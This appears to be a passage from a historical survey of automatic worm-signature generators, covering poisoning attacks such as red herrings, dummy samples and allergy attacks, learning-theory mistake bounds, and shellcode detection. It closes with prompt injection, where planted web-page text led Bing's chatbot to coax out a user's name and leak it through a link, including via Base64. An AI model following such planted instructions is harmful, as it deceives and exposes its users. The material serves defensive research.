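In an invented example, suppose every worm copy scores 6, 4 percent of harmless requests score 8, and all other requests score 1. A threshold of 5 catches the worm but blocks 4 percent of legitimate traffic. A threshold of 7 misses every worm copy and still blocks the 4 percent. A threshold of 9 blocks nothing. The attacker benefits whether or not 4 percent exceeds Polygraph's permitted false positive rate. If it does, Polygraph would choose the threshold of 9 and let the worm through. Otherwise, it would block the 4 percent of legitimate requests.

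Collecting more samples doesn't help, because the learner's counts are already accurate. The misleading features really are more common in the worm than in ordinary traffic. The rule fails because it adds up their weights as if they were independent evidence, when they tend to appear together in harmless traffic.

The evidence for this attack in *Paragraph* is a calculation that depends on the attacker guessing how often certain features occur in an innocuous pool they can't see. The calculation left considerable room for wrong guesses. Perdisci and colleagues measured their 11.74 percent false-positive rate in a similar attack on recorded web requests, although theirs needed dummies in the suspicious pool. Newsome and colleagues found that dummies make the attack easier but it can work without them.

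An attacker might also tamper with the innocuous pool. Polygraph's designers had proposed filling it with traffic recorded before anyone was likely to have known about the flaw, so that nobody could have planted the worm's invariants there. An attacker could still plant the misleading features, because they don't have to be related to the flaw. A patient attacker could plant them before finding any flaw to exploit.

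### Making the generator block legitimate traffic

In an allergy attack, the attacker gets the generator to produce a rule that blocks traffic the victim needs. Earlybird's designers had foreseen this attack in 2004. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that it worked against Autograph.

Chung and Mok targeted requests for three pages on the University of Texas computer science website. They ran ten rounds of attack at each of a range of Autograph settings. At every setting where the attack traffic was long enough for Autograph to use, at least eight of the ten rounds produced one or more signatures that would block the target. They had given Autograph a list of exceptions that covered everything it would normally extract from the target requests, but the list failed because Autograph could extract slightly different strings from partial copies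 of the same requests.

Many of the signatures blocked far more than the target page. They matched every request from Internet Explorer, the browser that Chung and Mok had used to create the target requests. However, Autograph received only the attack traffic and the replies to it, whereas on a live network other suspicious traffic would have competed with the attack. Chung and Mok expected that an attacker could overcome this by sending more traffic, but they did not test it.

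Defenders could compare each new signature with a record of normal traffic before using it. Chung and Mok objected that this would take too much memory and time, noting that Polygraph could need several minutes with five days of web traffic. Hamsa's speed suggests that faster software could weaken that objection. Their other objection is harder to overcome, because a record of past traffic can't contain requests for pages that don't exist yet. News sites put dates in their page addresses, and Microsoft numbered its security bulletins in sequence, so outsiders could predict some future addresses. A signature that blocked only those addresses would pass the check, then block legitimate requests once the pages were published. Chung and Mok proposed this version of the attack but didn't test it.

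An allergy attack causes harm that would not have occurred without a signature generator, and the harm continues until someone finds and removes the bad signature. A worm that evades a signature leaves the victim no worse off than having no generator. Chung and Mok therefore considered allergy attacks a more pressing problem than polymorphic worms. They said the root cause was that generators add a string to a rule without checking what it contributes to an infection.

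### Checking labels and working out what features do

One defense against these attacks is to label a message as an attack only after watching it exploit a program. Taint analysis does this by marking data from outside the program, tracking it as the program runs, and raising an alarm if the program uses it unsafely, for example as the address of the next instruction to run. Newsome and Song (2005) proposed it in *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* to detect most types of exploit without the program's source code.

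A dummy that exploits nothing never sets off this alarm, so taint analysis stops the attack that Perdisci and colleagues demonstrated. It does not stop red herrings, because the messages that carry them are real exploits. Perdisci and colleagues also thought that such monitoring worked mainly against worms that attack applications, such as Code Red and Slammer, and was ineffective against worms that attack the operating system, such as Sasser.

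Accurate labels make allergy attacks harder but don't rule them out. Newsome and Song's TaintCheck could derive a simple signature from three bytes of the value an exploit uses to take control of a program. Chung and Mok argued that an attacker could choose those bytes to match legitimate traffic, unless the system also checked that the value led to the worm's code. The attacker would still have to send a working exploit, which is more complicated and riskier than sending dummies.

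The red herrings eventually run out because the generator keeps all past samples, as Newsome and colleagues assume throughout. Once it has seen one copy of the worm without a given feature, the unordered rule never requires that feature again. But the 330,000 infections in the simulation occurred even with every sample kept, so keeping them guarantees only that the attack eventually ends. It can't fix the Bayes rule, whose problem doesn't shrink as samples accumulate. Newsome and colleagues also left open how a real system should recognise which samples belong together over time.

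The more thorough remedy is to analyse what each feature does. A system that monitors a server while an attack takes it over can identify which parts of the message made the attack succeed. It can then ignore red herrings, which the attack doesn't need. Its signatures can also include conditions that a set of fragments can't express, such as a minimum length for a field.

Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, based their signatures on the flaw being exploited instead of the wording of the attack. Each signature describes the set of all inputs that can exploit the flaw. A signature that described this set exactly would catch every variant of a worm that exploits the flaw, however the worm's author rewrote it.

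*Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) spreads detection over many machines that do not need to trust one another. After detecting an attack, it replays the attack in isolation and identifies which conditions on the input led to the takeover. Its filters block only inputs that meet those conditions. Chung and Mok judged from the published design that an allergy attack would not work against it.

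The drawback is that someone has to run the vulnerable software under observation, whereas Polygraph and Hamsa need only a view of the network. Kong, Jhi and colleagues, who developed the later system *SAS*, add that this kind of analysis is often too slow for live network traffic and that attackers have ways to obstruct it. SAS does the heavy analysis only while learning. It discards bytes that don't appear to do anything useful as program code, learns a statistical pattern from what remains, and checks new traffic against that pattern. In experiments it withstood injected noise better than Polygraph and Hamsa did. That advantage depends on dummies containing little that looks like working code, and the system applies only to attacks that carry code.

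Newsome and colleagues left open the possibility of learning from bytes alone, but thought it would require learners with a proven limit on their mistakes that holds even when an attacker picks the worst possible samples and order. In 2008, researchers proved how low such a limit could go.

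## 2007 to 2010: attacks with little that stays fixed

Polygraph and Hamsa assume that every working copy of an attack contains fragments that are rare in harmless traffic, but their designers tested them only on memory-corruption exploits, which overwrite part of a program's memory. In 2007, two studies tested the generators on attacks that didn't fit this assumption, and a third measured how much the code inside an attack can vary.

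### Worms written in web scripting languages

*Catch Me, If You Can* (Van Gundy, Balzarotti and Vigna, 2007) cites a Symantec report that 66 percent of the vulnerabilities documented in the second half of 2006 affected web applications. Many of these flaws let an outsider send text that the site runs as a script. These attacks don't need a return address, which was one of the two main sources of invariants in the earlier tests. Scripting languages also offer a great many ways to write the same program.

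The three researchers built a test worm in PHP, a language that many websites use, and gave both generators ideal conditions. Each suspicious pool contained 5 to 200 copies of this one worm and no noise. The researchers then tested the signatures on 15,049 new copies of the worm and 32,286 harmless requests.

Without clustering, Polygraph's unordered and ordered rules caught every copy but flagged 52 and 50 percent of the harmless requests, respectively. The copies shared only fragments that also appear in ordinary requests, so the rules blocked any request for a page called `index.php`, a very common name for a site's main page. The percentages depend on how often that name appeared in the test traffic, but no operator could use a rule that blocks it.

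With clustering, Polygraph generated several narrower rules, which together missed 16 percent of new copies in the unordered version and 18 percent in the ordered one. Hamsa did far worse. A representative signature, derived from 200 copies, flagged nothing harmless but missed 92 percent of the worms. It consisted mostly of two-character fragments that appeared by chance in the worm's encrypted text. However, the comparison favours Polygraph because the researchers had to cut each sample to about one kilobyte to cope with its slowness.

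A filter that misses 16 percent of copies is still useful against a slow worm. If it protected every vulnerable machine, the early doubling time of an outbreak would grow about sixfold. Operators would have time to respond to Code Red, whose doubling time would rise from 37 minutes to nearly four hours, but not to Slammer, whose doubling time would rise from 8.5 seconds to just under a minute.

Van Gundy and colleagues made their worm vary as much as possible, but they did not try to mislead either system. The accidental matches between copies still had the same effect as red herrings.

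### Attacks that leave something out

Some attacks work because a message lacks something. In *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities*, Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues (2007) found an example in libpng, a software library that many programs used to display PNG images. Older versions skipped a length check if an image of a certain type had no colour table. Polygraph's unordered and ordered rules, and Hamsa's, can require a fragment to be present but not absent.

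The researchers collected more than 147,000 harmless images and generated signatures from simulated attacks on the flaw. At the median, the unordered, ordered and Hamsa rules missed every new copy. The best of them missed 82.7 percent, and the best Bayes rule missed 63 percent. Trying 300 combinations of Hamsa settings produced no better result.

These attacks contained return addresses, but they were of little use. In one version of the attack, the address always included the same two bytes, which also occurred in about 63 percent of the harmless training images. Compressed image data contains almost every short byte sequence somewhere. The same two bytes might have worked as part of a signature for web requests, which are mostly plain text.

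The generators had so little to distinguish the attacks that they used the date and time in the web server's replies. The suspicious samples shared those timestamps and the older innocuous pool didn't contain them, so they looked like excellent evidence. But a signature that included them could catch attacks for ten minutes at most.

Allowing rules to require that a part be missing would not be enough. An attacker could include a fake colour table in a part of the file where the program wouldn't treat it as one. A filter would have to interpret the image format as the program does to detect that the real table is missing.

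### Measuring how much disguised code varies

Attacks on memory flaws often carry shellcode, machine code that the victim's computer runs once the attack has taken control. A polymorphic engine disguises shellcode, typically by encrypting each copy with a new key. Only the decoder, a routine of about 30 to 50 bytes that decrypts the rest, has to arrive unencrypted. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) asked whether decoders have enough in common for a signature or statistical model to recognise them as a class.

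They generated 10,000 decoders with each of six engines and treated a decoder of *d* bytes as a point in *d*-dimensional space. An engine whose decoders vary widely produces a widely scattered cloud of points. Their first measure, variation strength, is the average spread of the cloud along its own axes:

$$\text{variation strength} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\lambda_i}$$

Each λ is an eigenvalue of the cloud's covariance matrix, and its square root is the standard deviation along one axis. The result would be zero for an engine that produced the same decoder every time, and is about 74 for completely random bytes.

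An engine could score well on this measure merely by moving the same block of code to different positions. The second measure, propagation strength, corrects for that. It takes pairs of decoders, rotates one of each pair until the two match as closely as possible, and averages the remaining distances:

$$\text{propagation strength} = \left(1-\frac{\eta}{d}\right)\times \text{average distance between aligned decoders}$$

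Here η is the number of bytes that are the same in every decoder, so an engine that leaves fixed bytes loses part of its score. The researchers multiplied the two strengths and divided by the result for random bytes, so a final score of 1 means as varied as random data. The figures below come from the extended version of the study, *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode* (2009):

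| Engine | Variation strength | Propagation strength | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call4dWord | 14.62 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Fnstenv Mov | 15.70 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Jumpcall Additive | 44.62 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Shikata Ga Nai | 53.24 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| CLET | 53.00 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| ADMmutate | 68.76 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Random bytes | 73.74 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

An engine can score high and still be easy to catch, because the score measures average variation and a signature needs only one part that never varies. CLET came second, yet all its decoders contained the same nine bytes. If those bytes are rare in harmless traffic, a single signature catches everything CLET produces. Hamsa's own tests had included CLET, and the fixed bytes may help explain why Hamsa did so well on it.

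But the six engines shared no such fixed part, so a signature for one engine's decoders would not help detect another's. ADMmutate left only four fixed bytes, which Song and colleagues considered too few for a signature.

They also searched for decoders that no existing engine had produced. A program started from about 45,000 known examples, altered and recombined ten-byte strings, ran each one, and kept those that rewrote nearby memory as a decoder does. After several weeks it had found about two million different strings, with no sign of running out. Their byte values were spread almost evenly across the possible range.

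Song and colleagues concluded from this that modelling the whole class was probably intractable, whether with signatures or common statistical models. If every 30-byte decoder needed its own signature, a complete list could have up to 2<sup>240</sup> entries. A looser model would also match harmless data, and on a fast network even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per packet could mean hundreds of alerts a second.

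The evidence supports only "probably". Two million strings are a tiny fraction of the 2<sup>80</sup> possible ones, and the search accepted much simpler code than a real decoder. A large class also isn't necessarily hard to describe, since a short rule can cover an enormous number of strings. The search does show that decoders needn't share a fragment or a typical mix of bytes. They still share a behaviour, and the search program recognised all two million by running them.

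Song and colleagues recommended modelling normal traffic instead of attacks. That advice looked less safe after *English Shellcode* (Mason, Small and colleagues, 2009) showed that software could automatically turn machine code into text resembling English prose.

### Describing the flaw

Other researchers had already stopped trying to describe the payload. Brumley and colleagues described the flaw instead. They define a vulnerability as a program *P* together with a condition *c* that marks unsafe behaviour, such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data. The ideal signature matches exactly this set of inputs:

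$$L_{P,c} = \{x : \text{running } P \text{ on } x \text{ meets condition } c\}$$

They illustrate the idea with a small invented program. It accepts requests made up of the letter G or g, any number of spaces, and a web address, but it has room for only four characters of the address. The signature is G or g, then any number of spaces, then five or more characters that aren't spaces. Those characters can be anything other than spaces, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising them.

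To derive a signature for a real program, the method needs the program's machine code, one working exploit, and a record of the instructions that ran when the exploit succeeded. It finds the routes through the program from the point where the input arrives to the point where the unsafe behaviour occurs, and works out what an input must look like to follow them. The signature can take three forms:

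- **A cut-down copy of the program** can be exact, but checking an input might never finish.
- **A list of logical conditions on the input** always gives an answer, but it has to approximate any loops in the program.
- **A regular expression**, the kind of text pattern that filters commonly use, is the fastest to check and the least accurate. It can't verify a checksum, for example.

Only the first form can avoid both false positives and false negatives. For the other two, Brumley and colleagues chose to avoid false positives and accept some false negatives.

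The first signature covers only the route the sample exploit took. Later versions add other routes without more samples, whereas Hamsa's designers had recommended about 100.

Deriving the more accurate kind of regular expression can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the program. The prototype produced signatures for several real flaws, but it couldn't fully trace jumps whose destination the program calculates as it runs, so it could miss a route through the program. The method also works only if someone can state exactly what counts as unsafe behaviour.

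Vigilante addressed the related problem of warning other machines quickly without letting an attacker spread false warnings. When a monitored machine detects an attack, it broadcasts what Costa and colleagues call a self-certifying alert, which is a proof that the flaw exists. Any vulnerable machine can check the proof itself with little computation and reject the alert if it is false.

One monitored machine can therefore protect many others, most of which avoid the overhead of constant monitoring. But an alert proves only that the flaw is real, not that a filter derived from one attack will stop every other attack on the same flaw. The system also can't detect a worm before it reaches a monitored machine.

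ShieldGen, a 2007 system, used knowledge of the message format to alter parts of an exploit, then tested each altered copy on a monitored machine to see which parts mattered. Van Gundy and colleagues thought it might produce a good signature for the libpng flaw, since it could learn to ignore timestamps, but they did not test this. They expected its success against missing-part attacks in general to depend on which alterations it happened to try.

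### Running the traffic to see what it does

The systems above need access to the vulnerable program. *Network-Level Polymorphic Shellcode Detection Using Emulation* (Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, 2006) describes a detector that looks for behaviour a network monitor can observe without that access. It runs each incoming message as if it were a program on an emulator, a software imitation of a processor. Because shellcode may begin anywhere in a message, the detector starts a new run from each byte position.

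When run as code, most harmless data soon produces an invalid instruction and execution stops. A decoder keeps running, and it has to find out where in memory it is and then read the encrypted code that came with it. The detector raises an alarm if a run finds its location in memory and then reads at least 19 different places in the message.

In tests, the emulator correctly decrypted all 1,000 disguised copies from each of ten engines, including ADMmutate, whose decoders Song and colleagues would later score as almost random. In a live test against a Windows machine, the detector caught every combination of three exploits and the ten engines. It didn't need a pool of samples, so it could catch the first copy of an attack, and an attacker had no learner to poison.

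False alarms were rare. An early version of the test, with a looser check for the first behaviour, found no more than five such reads in any of about 2.7 million recorded network streams. Of two million streams of random data, 81 had seven or more. After the researchers tightened the check, the highest count in the random data was six, below the alarm threshold of 19.

The drawback was computing time. The detector examined up to 64 kilobytes of a stream, and the researchers suggested a limit of 2,048 instructions per run, so one stream could require about 134 million instructions at worst. In practice, most runs ended early, and the detector skipped many starting positions in binary data, though it could skip fewer in web requests.

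The detector missed shellcode that didn't decrypt itself. An attacker could also evade it with a decoder that relied on data in the victim's memory, which a network monitor can't see, or one that used up the instruction limit before decryption began. The emulator ran only machine code, so it would not have recognised a worm written in PHP.

Polychronakis and colleagues wrote that bypassing such detectors, including their own, had mostly been "relatively straightforward" and seemed to require nothing extra from attackers, while detection might demand a good deal from defenders. They tested their detector on existing engines, whose developers had not yet had any reason to evade it.

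### What became of payload signatures

There is little published evidence on the use of these generators outside research, and accounts from the time describe prototypes. Naraine, in *Academics Create Automatic Signature Generation Prototype*, called the work of Brumley and colleagues "highly theoretical and unproven in real world scenarios". eWeek reported that Microsoft had shown a prototype of Vigilante at its TechFest event.

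Van Gundy and colleagues noted in 2007 that no large-scale, highly polymorphic worm, the kind Polygraph and Hamsa were meant to stop, had yet appeared. Two years later, Mason and colleagues wrote that most observed attacks still used fairly simple polymorphic engines. Ordinary signatures could therefore remain useful for longer than the laboratory results suggested. Snort, a detector that matches traffic against signatures, was still widely used in 2009.

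Meanwhile, operating systems were making it harder for injected code to run. By 2009, as Song and colleagues describe, recent versions of Windows could block code from running in certain areas of memory. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the code, so varying its bytes doesn't help an attacker get past it.

Polymorphism had also spread to attacks delivered as web scripts. Song and colleagues blame one criminal toolkit, MPack, for tens of thousands of website compromises. MPack hid its scripts under several layers of encryption and randomisation. Because the scripts were not machine code, neither a signature for machine-code decoders nor the emulator would have caught them.

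## 2008: how many mistakes any rule learner can be forced to make

The attacks of 2006 and 2007 defeated particular systems, so a better learner might have resisted them. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved that, under assumptions common in the field, no system that extracts patterns from attack samples can fully resist such attacks. They adapted this result from learning theory, where researchers judge a learner by its mistake bound, the number of wrong answers it can give before it has the right rule.

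### Hiding each fragment among look-alikes

The model assumes that a correct rule exists and is an unordered set of *n* fragments, all of which an attack must contain. The attacker hides each fragment among look-alikes. A fragment's reflecting set is the fragment itself and everything else the generator could just as reasonably use in its place.

Suppose an attack needs `/lamp/` and `/teal/`, and the attacker has made `/oak/` look as suspicious as `/lamp/` and `/fern/` as suspicious as `/teal/`. The generator then has four candidate rules and no reason to prefer any of them. With *n* required fragments and *r* members in each reflecting set, there are *r*<sup>*n*</sup> candidates.

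The size of a reflecting set depends on the generator, the attacker's resources, and the flaw itself. An attacker can find many look-alikes if the generator checks only how rare each fragment is in normal traffic, and fewer if it also checks how rarely pairs of fragments occur together.

The 2006 tricks (red herrings, dummy messages and tampering with the innocuous pool) all make look-alikes. Venkataraman and colleagues cite them as evidence that reflecting sets exist for real systems, and expect such sets to exist for any algorithm that relies on traffic statistics. But the proof takes *r* as given and doesn't show how large an attacker could make the sets for a particular flaw.

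### Sixteen mistakes

After some initial training, the learner gets one message at a time. It predicts whether the message is an attack, receives the right answer, and updates its rule. The answers are always correct, as if a system like TaintCheck had supplied them. The learner can use any form of rule, however complicated. The attacker chooses the messages and knows which algorithm and features the learner uses, though not necessarily how its operator has tuned it.

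If a rule has four fragments, each in a reflecting set of 16, there are 64 fragments and 65,536 candidate rules. The attacker sends a message containing every fragment from three of the sets and half of the fragments from the fourth. The message is an attack if that half includes the fourth set's real fragment, and not otherwise. The learner cannot determine which is the case from the data it has received so far.

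*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes an adversary who exploits this position by declaring every prediction wrong. If the learner calls the message an attack, the adversary says it was harmless, so the real fragment must be in the half missing from the message. If the learner calls it harmless, the adversary says it was an attack, so the real fragment must be in the half that was present. Either way, the learner has made a mistake and 8 possibilities remain. Three more mistakes reduce them to one. Repeating this for the other three sets brings the total to 16 mistakes, or *n* log *r* with the logarithm in base 2.

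A real attacker can't decide after the fact what a flaw requires, but the worst case is the same because a deterministic learner always gives the same answers to the same messages. The adversary could work through the whole exchange in advance and find a fixed rule and a sequence of messages that produce the same 16 mistakes. The learner might make fewer mistakes on a different rule.

Making the learner choose at random only halves the number of mistakes. If the true rule is equally likely to be any of the candidates, the learner has an even chance of getting each of the 16 questions wrong, so it gets eight wrong on average.

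The table gives the lower bounds for four fragments, with reflecting sets of 16 and then 32:

| Learner | What an attacker can force | *r* = 16 | *r* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | *n* log *r* mistakes | 16 | 20 |
| Randomised | ½ *n* log *r* mistakes on average | 8 | 10 |
| Never flags a harmless message | *n*(*r* − 1) missed attacks | 60 | 124 |
| Never misses an attack | *r*<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 false alarms | 65,535 | 1,048,575 |

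Extra look-alikes help the attacker little against the learners in the first two rows. Doubling every reflecting set, for example, adds only four mistakes for a deterministic learner. Extra look-alikes become a problem when an operator insists that one type of error must never happen.

### The price of never making one type of error

A learner that must never flag a harmless message has to let a message through if any remaining candidate rule classifies it as harmless. The attacker can send an attack that contains all 64 fragments except one look-alike. The learner can't rule out that the missing fragment is required, so it lets the attack through. From this mistake it learns only that this one fragment is unnecessary. The attacker can repeat this for each of the 15 look-alikes in each of the four sets, causing 60 misses.

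The worm that Newsome and colleagues modelled in 2006 exploited the same weakness in Polygraph's unordered rule by dropping its red herrings one at a time.

A learner that must never miss an attack can be forced to make far more mistakes. It has to flag any message that any remaining candidate would flag. The attacker sends harmless messages containing exactly one fragment from each set, so that each message matches exactly one candidate. Each false alarm rules out only that candidate, so the attacker can force 65,535 false alarms, one for each wrong candidate.

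The two cases differ so much because an attack carries more information than a harmless message. An attack must contain all the required fragments, so the learner can rule out any fragment missing from it. A harmless message lacks at least one required fragment, but the learner can't tell which. Venkataraman and colleagues compare this to learning what a flower is only from flowers, or only from things that aren't flowers.

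A little tolerance reduces these bounds a great deal. If the learner may miss up to *t* attacks, the number of false alarms in the last row falls to

$$r^{\,n/(t+1)}-1$$

One permitted miss therefore cuts the bound from 65,535 to 255. The attacker can handle the fragments in two pairs, always including every fragment from the pair it isn't testing. Each pair has 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. The learner can use its one miss to settle one pair immediately, but must then work through the other pair's combinations by raising false alarms. With three permitted misses, the bound is only 15.

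In the opposite case, where the learner may raise up to *t* false alarms, the attacker can force (*n* − *t*)(*r* − 1) misses. Allowing one false alarm reduces the 60 misses to 45, and allowing three reduces them to 15. These are error counts, not rates, so they don't translate directly into the false-positive limits that operators set. Still, the result suggests that tuning a filter to make almost no false alarms makes it easier for an attacker to keep evading it.

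### Learners that come close to the limit

Since these are lower bounds, a learner could in principle do much worse. Littlestone's paper contains two methods that don't.

The halving algorithm keeps every candidate rule that fits the answers so far and predicts by majority vote. When a prediction is wrong, it deletes the candidates that made it, which are at least half of those remaining. Starting from 65,536 candidates, it can make at most 16 mistakes, which is exactly the number an attacker can force. But the list of candidates soon becomes too long to store. Ten required fragments, each with a reflecting set of 100 members, would give 10<sup>20</sup> candidates.

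Littlestone's second method, Winnow, needs only one weight per fragment. Littlestone designed it for rules that apply when any one of several features is present. A signature requires all of its fragments, but one can turn it around: a message is harmless if any required fragment is missing. With the 64 fragments of the example, Winnow could then work as follows:

1. Give each fragment a weight of 1.
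2. For each message, add up the weights of the missing fragments. If they come to more than 32, call the message harmless. Otherwise, call it an attack.
3. After missing an attack, set the weights of all the missing fragments to zero, because the attack worked without them.
4. After a false alarm, double the weights of all the missing fragments, because at least one of them must be required.

A required fragment never loses its weight, because every attack contains it. Every false alarm doubles the weight of at least one required fragment, and no weight can rise above 64. Each of the four required fragments can therefore double in weight at most six times, which limits Winnow to 24 false alarms. The total weight starts at 64. A false alarm adds at most 32 to it and a miss removes at least 32, so 24 false alarms allow at most 26 misses.

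Winnow therefore makes at most 50 mistakes here. Venkataraman and colleagues give its bound as *n*(log *r* + log *n*), which comes to 24, but that formula leaves out a constant factor of about two. Either figure is far below 65,535. Winnow also doesn't require the number of fragments in the rule to be specified in advance.

Unlike Polygraph's Bayes rule, Winnow changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. The tradeoff is that it can produce both false positives and false negatives while it learns.

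Littlestone points out that a mistake bound doesn't show how early the mistakes will occur. An adversary could repeat one easy message for as long as it liked before sending anything new. A signature with a long clean record may therefore not have been tested on the variants it would get wrong.

### When normal traffic keeps its distance

The argument for 16 mistakes relies on harmless messages that closely resemble attacks, some missing only one required fragment. Ordinary users may never send such messages. Venkataraman and colleagues therefore considered an easier task, in which the learner has to classify correctly only attacks and the harmless messages that regularly occur in normal traffic.

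They measured the gap between the two with an overlap ratio, *d*, the largest fraction of the true rule's fragments that appear together in normal traffic. If a rule has ten fragments and normal messages contain at most five of them at once, *d* is 0.5. For a rule with *n* fragments, *d* can be at most (*n* − 1)/*n*, because if all the fragments appeared together in normal traffic, the rule would flag harmless messages.

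For learners that give each fragment a weight and compare the total with a threshold, known as linear separators, the number of mistakes that an attacker can force falls to

$$\log_{1/d} r = \frac{\log r}{\log (1/d)}$$

With *r* = 16 and *d* = 0.5, the bound is 4 mistakes instead of 16. For a randomised learner, it is a quarter of that, or one mistake on average. For a deterministic learner, the bound is two mistakes at *d* = 0.25 and about ten at *d* = 0.75, the highest value possible with four fragments.

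A wide gap helps because the learner's weights can be inaccurate without causing errors. If every attack contains four required fragments and normal messages contain at most two, many different sets of weights will separate them.

The Apache attack in Polygraph's tests wasn't especially favourable by this measure. Ordinary web requests contain at least three of the attack's five required parts ("GET", "HTTP/1.1" and one "Host:"), so *d* is at least 0.6.

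The lower figure is still a lower bound, so a learner may still fail after four mistakes, and it applies to only one family of rules. Venkataraman and colleagues conclude only that extracting patterns may work for flaws whose signatures overlap very little with normal traffic, if few or no samples are mislabeled.

### What has to stay fixed

All of these learners eventually stop making mistakes because each mistake gives them information about a rule that doesn't change. The paper's slides list the conditions for this and warn that a learner may never settle on the right rule if any condition fails.

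One condition is that the labels are correct. The halving algorithm deletes every candidate that disagrees with a label, so a single wrong label can permanently delete the true rule. Similarly, if someone labels a harmless message as an attack, Winnow may set a required fragment's weight to zero, and doubling zero cannot restore it. The dummy messages of 2006 produced this kind of wrong label.

The learner must also keep updating its signature. If an operator installs a signature and never changes it, an attacker who finds one variant that gets through can keep using that variant, so the number of mistakes has no limit.

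Finally, the true rule has to stay the same. For a worm, the flaw in the victim's software largely ensures this. An attacker who moves to another flaw restarts the count of mistakes. Learning theorists have adapted Winnow to follow a rule that changes, but its mistakes then increase with the number of changes. If no flaw determines the attack's contents, as may be true of prompt injection, there might be no fixed rule to learn.

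The assumption that a correct rule exists can fail even for worms. Copies of the 2007 PHP worm shared only commonplace fragments, and the libpng attack depended on something being absent. No unordered set of fragments could have described either one well, so a learner restricted to such sets would have kept making mistakes.

Venkataraman and colleagues extend the bounds to other systems that learn from attack properties the attacker can manipulate. The bounds don't cover every kind of signature generator, because those that derive a signature from the vulnerable program, like the one Brumley and colleagues had built, rely much less on such properties.

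### Learning faster than a worm spreads

A mistake bound doesn't measure the damage each mistake does. In the worm model that Newsome and colleagues used in 2006, 60 missed samples would let a worm infect about 5.8 percent of the vulnerable machines before the generator had the right rule, and 16 would let it infect about 1.6 percent.

In *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes*, Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019) asked how quickly a learner must improve to contain a worm. They were puzzled that malware still spread widely when systems such as Hamsa could reportedly produce good signatures from a few hundred samples. Earlier models of worm outbreaks focused on how fast the worm searched for victims, or on patching and cleaning machines. Their model also included a filter that improves with every sample.

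After the defender has collected *l* samples, the filter misses the next attack with probability

$$\left(\frac{A}{A+l}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The constant *A* delays learning, and the exponent α controls how quickly the filter improves after that. If *A* is 1,000, after 9,000 samples a filter with α = 1 misses 10 percent of attacks, while one with α = 2 misses 1 percent.

Each probe that a worm sends might infect a machine, and might also give the defender a sample. Suppose that *k* of the network's *N* addresses belong to vulnerable machines, and that the defender captures a share λ of the worm's messages. Early in an outbreak, the number of new infections for each new sample is then

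$$\frac{k}{N\lambda}\left(\frac{A}{A+l}\right)^{\alpha}$$

As in the 2006 model, the worm's speed makes no difference. Adding up the infections over all future samples gives a finite total only if α is greater than 1. In that case, starting from one infected machine, the total can't exceed

$$1+\frac{k}{N\lambda}\cdot\frac{A}{\alpha-1}$$

If α is 1 or less, the model gives no such ceiling. At exactly 1, infections keep growing, though only in proportion to the logarithm of time. So a filter can fail to contain the worm even if its miss rate keeps falling towards zero.

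Valizadeh and van Dijk illustrated this with Code Red's figures of 350,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion internet addresses. They set *A* to 1,000 and assumed that the defender captured one in every thousand of the worm's messages. The worm could then infect at most 83 machines with α = 2, or 42 with α = 3. Solving their equations numerically gave about 80 and 42, and the average of 100 simulated outbreaks with α = 2 was close to the predicted figure.

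These totals are small mainly because the monitoring is so extensive. To capture one in a thousand of a randomly probing worm's messages, a defender would have to watch about 4.3 million addresses. With the 1,000 addresses that Newsome and colleagues assumed, the ceiling for α = 2 rises to 350,001, more than the number of vulnerable machines. A version of the equations that accounts for the worm running out of targets gives infections of about 63 percent of the vulnerable machines. So a defender with few monitors could meet the condition on α and still lose most of those machines. An attacker gains more from avoiding the monitors than from spreading faster, as Valizadeh and van Dijk also observe.

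The model also makes the idealised assumptions that filters cover the whole network and receive new signatures instantly. The paper doesn't estimate α for Polygraph, Hamsa or any other real generator, so it shows what a learner would have to achieve but not whether any has achieved it.

Valizadeh and van Dijk left out attackers who deliberately mislead the learner. They argued that worm authors usually don't change an attack after releasing it, and that nobody had yet observed such deception outside the laboratory. For attackers who do mislead the learner, they referred readers to the 2008 bounds and warned that more samples may make a filter worse.

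## 2022 to 2024: hand-written rules meet attacks in plain language

Willison named prompt injection in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. Later that year, Perez and Ribeiro showed that users could make applications built on the language model GPT-3 abandon their task or reveal their hidden instructions.

In a 2023 study of indirect injection, Greshake and colleagues tested Bing's chatbot on web pages saved on their own computers, to keep anyone else from encountering the planted text. In one test, the text contained an instruction to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but no advice on how to do it. The chatbot answered a question about the weather, then asked about the user's plans and job. Once it had the name, it offered a link containing a scrambled version of it, which would have passed the name to an attacker.

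Bing already had a filter that ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it did not stop such text when it arrived in a web page. The researchers also wrote an injection in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters and digits, and the chatbot decoded and followed it.

Greshake and colleagues didn't measure how often their attacks worked, but they report that the planted text often succeeded on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. Their attack on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot was less reliable and lost much of its effect inside larger programs.

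### The first filters

Developers responded by screening text before it reached the model. The simplest screens were regular expressions, each matching a known attack phrase and its close variations. Some tools used YARA, a pattern language from malware analysis. A YARA rule lists several strings and specifies which must be present, so it can express the same unordered sets as Polygraph, except that a person chooses the strings.

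Hand-written rules run quickly and seldom flag text that contains no attack vocabulary, but they miss paraphrases and attacks in other languages. In 2026, Munirathinam ran one pack of regular expressions on several public test sets, with very uneven results:

| Test set | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject (entries to a Microsoft challenge) | 978 of 1,000 | none in the set |
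| InjecAgent (attacks in tool results) | 1,796 of 2,108 | not tested |
| Open-Prompt-Injection (five attack templates) | 128 of 200 | 0 of 8 |
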